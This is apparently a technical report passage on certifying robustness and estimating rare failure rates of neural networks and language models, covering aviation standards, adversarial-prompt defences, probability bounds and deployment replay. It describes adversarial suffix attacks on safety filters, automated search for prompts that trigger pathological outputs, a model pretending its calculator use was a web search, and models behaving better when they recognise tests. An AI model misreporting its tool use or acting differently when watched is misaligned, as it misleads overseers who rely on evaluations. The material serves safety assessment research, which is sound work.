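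EASA also publishes technical guidance in a series of concept papers. Issue 02 covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave a target publication date of June 2026, so an applicant should check for a final text before relying on the draft. EUROCAE's list of planned documents schedules the supporting information for June 2027.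 Longuet and colleagues note that the draft calls local robustness "stability".

Outside aviation, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks.

The public descriptions of these documents include no method for converting local robustness results into a failure probability. EASA could add one to its specifications, but for now an applicant who relies on such a conversion should expect to justify every step to the regulator.

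A certificate can more easily support a requirement about robustness itself, such as that sensor noise up to a stated limit must not change the output. Even this requirement can be hard to verify for a whole system. Longuet and colleagues could verify the two neural networks in their satellite algorithm, each with a single hidden layer of ten neurons. But the networks take histograms as input rather than sensor readings. An earlier stage estimates the friction in the wheel, detects sudden changes in it and summarises those changes in the histograms.

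The disturbances that worried the satellite experts, such as noise, missing data and a slowly drifting sensor, affect the sensor readings. To prove the whole algorithm robust, the researchers would have had to work out every histogram that a disturbed series of readings could produce, then verify the network on all of them. They couldn't do this directly because the algorithm wasn't designed with verification in mind. Their proofs therefore cover a range of histograms rather than the range of sensor readings that the requirement concerns.

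## What can be certified about a language model's response to one prompt and its variants?

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get an acceptable response on one run and a harmful one on the next. The basic quantity is the elicitation probability, the probability that a given prompt produces a specified behaviour.

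Prompts are also discrete. A pixel can change by 2/255, but the smallest possible change to a prompt is a whole character or token, which can reverse its meaning. Each concept from image certification has a rough, flawed counterpart for text.

| Image classifier | Language model | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | All prompts within r edits | One edit can change the correct response |
| Cell with a single correct label | All prompts with the same meaning | No formula decides which prompts belong |
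| Predicted label | A probability distribution over responses | Two runs can give different results |
| Ground truth | A judge's verdict on the response | Many responses are acceptable, and the judge makes mistakes |

The judge can be a person, a list of banned words or a second model.

### Prompts within a few edits

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million variants that differ by a single replacement, and nearly all of them are nonsense. An ordinary rewording that changes half the tokens is at least ten edits away.

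Texts with different correct labels can be a single edit apart, so r-separation fails at the smallest possible radius. Inserting "never" turns "I would stay here again" into a complaint. If a classifier labels the original correctly and is certified to keep that label under any one edit, it must mislabel the complaint, as with the altered digits.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, avoided this problem by certifying in one direction only. They wanted a safety filter to keep recognising a harmful request after someone adds up to d tokens to the end. Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. One of them must be the original request, so for every addition α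 of at most d tokens,

P(erase-and-check rejects prompt + α) ≥ P(filter flags prompt)

The assessor only has to measure the filter on unaltered harmful prompts. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate was 92% on 520 prompts from a research benchmark. With DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier trained for the task, the rate was 100% on 120 test prompts. By the 3/n rule, 120 detections without a miss support a miss rate of at most 2.5% on harmful prompts of the same kind.

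A filter that flags everything would also have a certified detection rate of 100%, so the figure means little without the rate of false alarms. Erasing tokens can cause false alarms by turning "How do I kill a process that has frozen?" into "How do I kill a". With up to 20 tokens erased, about 97% of safe prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. If 100 out of 100,000 prompts were harmful, the Llama 2 version would catch about 92 of them and reject about 3,000 safe prompts. The pass rates may not hold for real users, since Kumar and colleagues generated the safe prompts with ChatGPT.

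The procedure also works for tokens inserted elsewhere, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a 50-token prompt and d = 20, there are 20 shortened versions if the added tokens are at the end, about 1,000 if they form one block anywhere, and about 10¹⁴ if they can be scattered. In every case, the guarantee concerns the filter's verdict on the prompt. It doesn't cover reworded requests or the model's response to a prompt that passes.

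### Smoothing for text and generated answers

Randomised smoothing can certify a text classifier against insertions, deletions and replacements alike. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, delete random tokens from many copies of a text, classify what is left of each copy and take the majority vote. If two texts differ in r replaced tokens and each token has probability p of deletion, then all r differences disappear with probability pʳ. What remains of the two texts then has the same distribution. So if the winning label has vote share v on the first text, its share on the second is at least

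v − (1 − pʳ)

With two labels, v = 0.99 and p = 0.9, the share stays above one half for up to six replacements. This requires a classifier that still works when 90% of the words are missing, which is plausible for a long review but not for a short question. *AdaptDel* therefore deletes a larger fraction of the words in longer texts.

This raised the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods on four tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, with at most a small loss of accuracy. The median number of texts in the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which amounts to about five more edits for a 200-token text, because each further replacement multiplies the number of texts by a million or more. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance only approximates similarity of meaning. *CluCERT* (2025) takes more account of meaning by replacing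 random words with similar ones instead of deleting them.

These methods certify classifiers, which output one label from a short list. Generated answers need a rule for when two of them count as the same, or a difference of one comma would invalidate the certificate. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to sort the answers into harmful and harmless, or to group those with the same meaning. Smoothing then takes the vote over these groups.

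The judge makes mistakes, so the assessor has to correct the vote. If the judge puts a share q of the answers in the winning group and errs with probability ε, the true share is

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

For q = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, p is 0.969. The correction raises the share because random errors in both directions move a large majority towards one half. Seferis and colleagues conclude that an assessor who knows only that ε is below one half can safely use q without the correction.

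But the formula assumes that the judge errs equally often in both directions, and an assessor should worry about judges that tend to miss harmful answers. Suppose half of the answers are harmful, and the judge misses 30% of those but never flags a harmless one. It then rates 65% of the answers harmless, which gives a certified radius of 0.39σ when the correct radius is zero.

Even with a perfect judge, the certificate covers only the majority verdict. If 60% of the responses to noisy copies are harmless, the radius is 0.25σ, even though the other 40% are harmful. A user who receives a single response has a much weaker assurance than the word "certified" suggests.

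Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images as well as text, and added noise only to the image. Using 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four graphics cards and gave about half the radius obtained with 10,000 copies. Seferis and colleagues describe finding a suitable noise distribution for prompts as an open problem.

### The probability of a harmful response to one prompt

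*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) bounds the elicitation probability p of a fixed prompt. The upper bound comes from sampling responses and applying the Clopper–Pearson formula. The lower bound uses the probabilities the model computes for every token it could write.

All possible responses form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of a branch is the product of the token probabilities along it. Suppose a response starts with "Sure" with probability 0.02, and the next token makes it harmful with probability 0.3. That branch has probability 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, so p, the probability of a harmful response, is at least 0.006 whatever the rest of the tree contains. A second harmful branch with probability 0.0001 raises the bound to 0.0061.

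The lower bound holds with certainty, provided the search counts each branch only once. The published pseudocode for the second stage of the search doesn't remove a branch after counting it, so an implementation needs to add that step. Nazeri and colleagues decide which branches to explore first by using a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless responses. If this direction guides the search poorly, the bound is lower than it could be but still valid.

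The method also assumes that a harmful response stays harmful whatever follows. This is reasonable for dangerous instructions, but not for a false statement that the model corrects in its next sentence.

On small networks, branch and bound also gives an upper bound by adding up the regions proved safe. Here that would mean adding up the probabilities of complete harmless responses, because an unfinished response can still become harmful. If every token in a 128-token response had probability 0.9, the whole response would have a probability of 1.4 in a million. It would take hundreds of thousands of such responses to cover most of the tree's probability, and typical responses are less predictable.

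The table gives results at temperature 1, where the software uses the model's token probabilities without sharpening them. The software picks each token from the 20 most likely, and each method was limited to about 1,000 generated tokens.

| Request | Model | Lower bound on p | Upper bound (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, with a stated peaceful purpose | Phi-4 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 28.4% |
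| Ingredients of an explosive for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.2% |
| How to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 11.9% |

None of the sampled responses was harmful, so sampling alone gave a lower bound of zero. The upper bounds are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 11 to 70 responses. In the second row, the two bounds still differ by a factor of more than 100,000. More sampling would lower the upper bound no faster than 3/n, where n is the number of sampled responses.

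A lower bound on p can refute a claim of safety but cannot support one. If p is at least 4.1 × 10⁻⁷, then ten million copies of the second request should produce at least four harmful responses on average.

A response counts as harmful if the judge flags it. For the first three requests, the judge was a list of three banned terms, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would count as harmful too. The bound applies only to the chosen sampling settings. For the second request, the bound was 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2, twelve orders of magnitude lower than at temperature 1.

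The only randomness in these bounds comes from the model's choice of tokens. User traffic adds the choice of prompt. If Op(x) is the probability that a user sends prompt x, and p(x) is its elicitation probability, then

λ = Σ Op(x) p(x)

A tight bound on one p(x) therefore says almost nothing about λ, unless users send that exact prompt very often.

### The average over a family of prompts

An assessor can cover more prompts by specifying a distribution over them, such as one question with randomly chosen names, typos or opening sentences. For each test, the assessor draws a prompt from this distribution, samples one response and gets the judge's verdict. The tests are independent, so the Clopper–Pearson formula applies without requiring any special properties of the model. Five failures in 250 tests give a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.6% for the average elicitation probability.

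An average failure rate of 2% over a family of prompts doesn't show whether every prompt fails 2% of the time or 2% of the prompts always fail. In the second case, a user who sends one of the failing prompts will get a bad response however often they retry it. To distinguish the two cases, the assessor has to run the same prompts repeatedly or find a way to certify them individually.

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) does the latter for multiple-choice and classification tasks, where the first token of the response is the answer. It uses 200 examples per task and 200 variants of each example. The variants are not meant to change the question. Some change the format, for instance from "Sentence 1:" to "Sentence [I]-", and others contain typos, markup or invisible characters.

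These changes can greatly reduce accuracy. On one question-answering task, new formats cut the balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the possible answers) of Llama 3.1 8B from about 88% to 33%. This isn't typical, because Zhou and colleagues selected tasks on which the model did well with the original prompts and lost more than 1% with the variants.

The certificate starts from the margin, which measures how far the example is from the point where the model would give a wrong answer. A variant shifts the margin, and the answer stays correct as long as the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is 2, and the variants lower it by 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average margin is then 1.5, which is five standard deviations above zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/5² = 4% of variants can have a margin at least that far below the average. The example therefore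 qualifies for a certificate with φ = 10%, which means the model answers at least 90% of the variants correctly.

This certificate covers correctness as well as stability, because the margin is measured against the right answer. In tests, balanced accuracy on variants of certified examples was at least 91.9% for every model and task that had such examples.

To get from examples to a population, take m random examples from a distribution and let s be the number with a certificate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of all examples that would qualify can fall below s/m, as it did for certified accuracy, and the model answers each of those correctly on at least 1 − φ of its variants. So with confidence 1 − ψ, the probability of a correct answer to a random variant of a random example is at least

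(1 − φ) · max{0, s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/2m)}

Qwen 3 8B had the best result, on a task of choosing titles for stories, where 66 of 70 examples had a certificate. This gives s/m = 66/70 = 0.943. With φ = 0.1 and ψ = 0.05, the square root is 0.162 and the bound is 0.9 × (0.943 − 0.162) = 70.2%, so the failure rate is at most 29.8%. On separate examples, the model's balanced accuracy under new formats was 100%.

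Those 66 certificates came after a correction that Zhou and colleagues call debiasing. Format changes tend to shift the model's scores in a systematic direction, so they predict the shift by linear regression and subtract it. Before the correction, none of the 70 examples had a certificate and the bound was zero. The averages over tasks, for format changes, are much lower than the best case:

| Model | Examples certified, before and after debiasing | Population bound on accuracy, before and after |
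|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9%, 17.4% | 0.4%, 8.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.9%, 36.4% | 3.7%, 22.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.4%, 55.7% | 2.0%, 37.9% |

For Qwen, the measured balanced accuracy after debiasing averaged 94.2% on the same tasks, so the bound of 37.9% is very loose. The formula counts every uncertified example as a complete failure, along with 10% of the certified ones. Even if there were unlimited examples and all of them were certified, the formula could not give a bound on the failure rate below φ. Reducing φ to one in a million would require margins 1,000 standard deviations above zero under Chebyshev's inequality.

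Direct testing is much more efficient for the population claim. If the model correctly answered one random variant of each of 70 fresh examples, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 4.2%. Both methods require knowing the correct answers. Unlike direct testing, the certificate identifies the examples on which the model is reliable across nearly all variants. However, Zhou and colleagues estimate the range of margin shifts from a sample of variants, and the population formula has no term for errors in those estimates.

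The bound applies to a distribution that combines benchmark questions with program-generated formats and typos. This distribution could resemble the traffic of a service that collects short answers through many slightly different templates. It differs greatly from chatbot traffic, in which users rephrase questions, add background and refer to earlier messages.

### Clusters of meaning as cells

Prompts could also be divided by meaning, with all rewordings of a prompt in one cell. An assessor could then use the same weighted sum over cells as for images, and there would be far fewer cells than strings.

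Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, gives a precise condition for treating prompts as interchangeable, in the context of systems that write computer code. The assessor first sorts outputs into classes, such as "correct program" and "incorrect program". Two prompts are interchangeable if they give each class the same probability, even if the individual programs differ. The compatibility defect is the largest total variation distance between the class distributions of any two prompts in a cell. If this defect is at most η in every cell, then testing one prompt xᵢ per cell is enough to estimate the failure rate to within η:

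|λ − Σ Opᵢ p(xᵢ)| ≤ η

For a system with several stages, the defects add up. If rewording can change the interpretation of a request by up to 1 percentage point, the code generation by up to 2 and the final check by up to 0.5, the probability of any final outcome changes by at most 3.5 points.

Prompts that look equivalent may fail this condition. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, format alone changed accuracy by tens of points, so a cell that contains all formats of a question can have a very large defect. The assessor could split the cell by format, but would then need to know how often users choose each format.

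The prompts in a cell must also share a standard for what counts as a good response, just as inputs to a classifier must share one correct label. Whether they do depends on what the assessor cares about. Priami gives the example of two sorting programs that return the same list, one of which also alters the original. They belong in the same class unless the original must stay intact. Similarly, two requests for the same chemical facts may need different responses if one states a harmful purpose, but software that clusters prompts by topic could easily put both in one cell.

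Measuring the defect takes many runs. Priami's formula requires about 240,000 responses per prompt to compare 1,000 pairs of prompts to within 1 percentage point, with two output classes and 95% confidence overall. Fewer runs are enough when failures are rare. If none of the 2,000 prompts fails in about 1,050 runs each, the exact binomial formula shows, with the same overall confidence, that every failure rate is below 1%, so the rates differ by less than 1 percentage point.

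Either way, the result covers only the tested pairs, while the defect is a maximum over every possible wording. If a thousand random pairs show no large difference, up to 0.3% of all pairs could still differ widely, by the 3/n rule. If the claimed failure rate is one in a million, the wordings in those pairs could account for nearly all the failures.

An assessor does not need a small defect if they draw several real wordings from each cell, in proportion to how often users choose them. The cells then do not have to be uniform, and mainly help spread the tests over different topics. But this requires a sample of actual prompts, and a new prompt may have a meaning that nobody has tested. Applying the Good–Turing estimate to the clusters gives a rough idea of how often that will happen.

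## Can the rate of a rare language-model behaviour in deployment be estimated?

Suppose a language model misbehaves on one request in a billion. A developer who tests it on 100,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing the behaviour, but a service that handles a billion requests a day will produce it about once a day. If the test finds no cases, the 3/n rule shows only that the rate is below 3 in 100,000, which still allows up to 30,000 cases a day on that service.

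Because λ is an average over all the prompts that users send, a rate of one in a billion could mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of eliciting the behaviour, or that one prompt in a billion always elicits it. A developer could study any prompt in the first case, but would have to find the right prompt or infer that it exists in the second.

### Sampling where failures are likely

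Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, called this problem low-probability estimation and studied a simple version of it. They fed random strings of tokens to three small language models, with one, two and four layers. The strings came from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They picked tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured with 4.3 billion random strings, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

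Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws test prompts from a distribution where the behaviour is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts that contain a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. The tester puts the word in half of the test prompts. Each of those prompts then gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. If 15% of all test prompts produce the behaviour, the estimated rate is 0.15 × 0.000002, or 3 in 10 million.

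The tester usually doesn't know which word to add. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's score. One of their methods adjusts each token's probability separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a single prompt that produces the target. The main version records the model's internal activations on 65,536 random prompts and splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across prompts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

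Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the main version of activation extrapolation. A simpler version, which fitted a normal curve to the scores, was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. But many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A developer with a real model wouldn't have those probabilities.

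Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate. They also applied multilevel splitting to the activations. It was the most accurate method for two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but activation extrapolation could do better when underestimates counted more. All of this work concerns single tokens from models far smaller than any commercial chatbot.

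Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to school mathematics problems. They varied the names and numbers in each problem to make a template with about 100,000 equally likely versions. With uniform sampling, measuring an error rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million tests. Their method instead identifies the values that occur in the failures found so far, draws those values more often, and repeats. In the best case for their method, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

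The method works because failures cluster. For one model, 82% of failures on one template came from versions with the fraction 2/7. But the method needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template where failures were too rare to study. A developer worried about a behaviour that has never appeared would have the same problem.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

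Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from prompts that haven't yet produced the behaviour. A prompt that gets a refusal nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and these small probabilities are evidence about prompts outside the test. The forecast has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
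2. Take the ten highest scores. If a share 1/n of the prompts have a score of at least ψₙ, fit the straight line ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b.
3. Extend the line to a larger n, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

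Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the tenth riskiest and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest. Then a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. Each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent of the probability by a third, from −6 to −4 to −2.7 to −1.8. (The paper also gives the equation solved for ψₙ, but with the wrong sign for b.)

| Riskiest prompt in | Elicitation probability |
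|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Averaging along the line can also give a failure rate. The riskiest 1% of prompts contribute about 1.3 failures per million requests to λ. More than 90% of that comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the part of the line the developer hasn't observed.

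To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They compared forecasts from small samples with results from up to 90,000 prompts or, for the chance of any failure, up to 500,000 random draws. The table gives the typical factor by which forecasts from 1,000 prompts were wrong. The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

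| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | 22 | 210 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |

An error of a factor of 22 would put the 1.7% in the example anywhere from 0.08% to 37%. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, because that takes only a single run of the model. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained key information. The typical error for the riskiest prompt was only a factor of 1.5, probably in part because these probabilities were much higher.

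Extrapolating along the line also requires a smooth tail. Suppose one request in a million contains an odd string that always triggers the behaviour. These requests add one failure per million to λ, nearly doubling the rate in the example, but a test of 1,000 prompts has only a 0.1% chance of including one. If the test includes none, the ten highest scores are the same whether or not the string exists. Kim and colleagues' results make such triggers plausible, since a single number in a question could account for most of a model's errors.

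### Directed sampling and its prompts

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a method from statistical physics called transition path sampling. They applied it to a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories, and asked how often it produces text that is very hard to read. The method starts with one completed story and repeats two steps:

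1. Cut the story at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
2. Keep or reject the new version by a rule that favours text with a higher reading-difficulty score.

The researchers ran this with ten strengths of preference for difficult text. Because they knew how strongly each run favoured difficult text, they could reweight the results to recover the model's ordinary probabilities. Using as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. When they doubled the number of steps, some of the lowest estimates changed by about their own size, so those estimates are reliable only to roughly an order of magnitude.

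Reading difficulty rises gradually, so the method can use it to measure progress towards the rare behaviour. For a behaviour that either happens or doesn't, such as an agent deleting a database, researchers have to devise a score that rises before the behaviour occurs.

The estimates also apply to a single prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) likewise directs the sampling of responses by continuing the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the behaviour. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also keeps the prompt fixed.

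*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) varies the prompt instead. Its tool, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses the vocabulary of a second language model, the surrogate, to turn them into a string of 40 tokens. It then uses multilevel splitting to move these numbers towards prompts that cause very long or repetitive responses. RareTrap needs only the target model's responses, so it works on commercial models.

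For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the behaviour was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. Three stages each kept the 10% of prompts with the longest responses, and 33.5% of the prompts in the fourth stage produced a response that long. The estimated rate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.4 in 10,000, from 3,700 responses. Ordinary sampling of 3,700 responses would have produced about one of that length. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

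These percentages depend heavily on the surrogate. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of a highly repetitive response was 5.0% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues say their results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The prompts are also unlike what people write, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude.

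| Study | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Random tokens, each drawn independently |
| Kim and colleagues | One problem template, with all versions equally likely |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts written by a language model about one topic |
| Dorman and colleagues | One story opening |
| Eshra and colleagues | Random numbers turned into tokens by a surrogate |

None of these is an operational profile. Importance sampling can correct for testing on a different distribution of prompts only if the tester knows how likely each prompt is in real use, and nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will type a given sentence.

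### Do the samplers find typical failures?

Importance sampling also fails if the failures it finds differ in kind from those that occur naturally. A model instructed to swear in its system prompt will produce plenty of profanity, but perhaps not the kind that appears unprompted. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *PosteriorBench*. They generated 50 million short responses from a small model to each of 20 real user prompts, a billion in total, and labelled them automatically for seven simple behaviours. From these they made 21 tasks, with behaviour rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ and real examples of every behaviour.

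A sampler must produce the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses. The benchmark then measures coverage (how well the sampler represents the real examples) and realism (how plausible the sampler's examples are under the original model). Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which average the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Coverage is averaged over real examples, and a perfect coverage score is zero.

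On one profanity task, the best system prompt had a coverage score of 25, so the sampler was about e²⁵, or 70 billion, times less likely to produce a typical real example than it should have been. A rate estimated from such a sampler will usually be far too low, because the sampler almost never produces the responses that make up most of the true rate. Fine-tuning the model on real examples gave a much better score of 3.1, but took 3.7 million runs of the model. Most of those runs were used to find examples by ordinary sampling, which the method is supposed to avoid.

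Across the 21 tasks, no method scored well with little computation. Every method did worse on two behaviours that a language model had to judge: encouraging suicide and falsely claiming to have a body. Neither was especially rare, occurring in about 2 and 9 of every 10,000 responses, respectively.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to get an operational profile is to use the requests that people sent to the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, cut each one after a user's message, and let the new model write the next response. An automatic judge checked each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same judge checked real traffic, so the researchers could compare their forecasts with outcomes.

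The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 54%. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains why such prompts make poor forecasts. They are designed to find faults, and the number of faults a tester finds depends little on how often users encounter them.

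The simulation did not clearly beat a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was better on 11 of 20 behaviours but no better on average. The table shows four of them, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
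| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The largest error, a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

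The sample size limits how rare a behaviour the simulation can reveal. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. In about 700,000 responses, a behaviour with a rate of 2.9 in 100,000 should appear 20 times on average, and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit can miss behaviours rarer than that, so a billion responses could contain up to 29,000 cases of a behaviour it missed. A failure that occurs once in ten million responses has only a 7% chance of appearing in the sample at all.

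Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. If a developer knew that a failure could occur only in the 1% of conversations about medicine, drawing 700,000 responses from those conversations would lower the limit by a factor of 100, to about three in ten million of all responses.

The sample also left out business customers, programmers who reach the model through other software, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let their data be used. Outsiders have no such logs. Using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

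### A judge that is wrong once in a thousand

Nobody can read millions of responses, so every large estimate depends on an automatic judge. If the judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, the share it flags is

sλ + f(1 − λ)

Suppose the true rate is one in a million, the judge catches 90% of failures, and its false-positive rate is 0.1%. Among ten million responses:

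| | Responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | 10,000 |

The flagged rate is 1,001 per million, about a thousand times the true rate. If the model never failed, the flagged rate would drop only to 1,000 per million.

To estimate λ to within 10% by subtracting the false positives, the developer would have to know f to within one in ten million, which would take about 100 billion responses already known to be harmless. More realistically, people could check all 10,009 flagged responses, or a second judge could check them first. If the second judge made errors at the same rate as the first but independently of it, only about ten false alarms would remain. Two language models are likely to be misled by the same responses, though, so the real number would be higher.

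Checking flagged responses doesn't reveal the failures that the judge missed. In the example, there is one missed failure among almost ten million unflagged responses. If the judge missed 90% of failures instead of 10%, the number of flags would hardly change.

Some judges have fewer false positives. Williams and colleagues' judge flagged extremist content in only 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 responses, so its false-positive rate for that category can't have been much higher than that. But they used the same judge for the forecast and the outcome, and it could be wrong in the same way both times. Their accuracy figures therefore show how well the simulation predicts what the judge will flag.

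### Users, agents and models that recognise tests

Jones and colleagues assume that users don't adapt, but attackers repeat prompts that work. In the worked forecast, the riskiest prompt in 100,000 succeeds 1.7% of the time, so someone who keeps sending it needs about 60 attempts on average to succeed. If they post it online and it comes to make up one request in 10,000, it adds 1.7 failures per million requests to λ, which more than doubles λ without any change to the model.

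A growing share of requests also start long tasks, in which a model acts as an agent and may call other software hundreds of times. If each of 300 calls independently has a one-in-a-million chance of serious failure, about one task in 3,300 will contain a failure. But the failures may not be independent, because a mistaken assumption at one step can lead to a run of bad actions. Zhao therefore recommends first defining the unit of assessment, such as a whole task.

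Replaying an agent's session is harder than replaying a chat because the new model may open files or call services that the old one didn't. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to imitate these systems' responses, and gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past calls. A third model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones and picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The study used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff. By the 3/n rule, finding no failures in that many sessions would support only a claim of at most one failure in 40,000.

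A model may also behave better when it infers that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of sessions from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model with these rates misbehaved only in sessions it classified as real use, traditional evaluations would measure less than an eightieth of its true rate of misbehaviour. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem because they consist of real requests. Their rates on three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic. A more capable model might still detect small differences between the simulation and the real service, especially in long sessions with simulated software.

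### What local guarantees could add

As with cells around sampled images, a guarantee for each tested prompt would not by itself lower the bound. With proofs for 700,000 randomly chosen real requests, the bound would still be about four failures per million. The developer could get the same bound by sampling one response to each request and finding no failures, if the judge made no mistakes.

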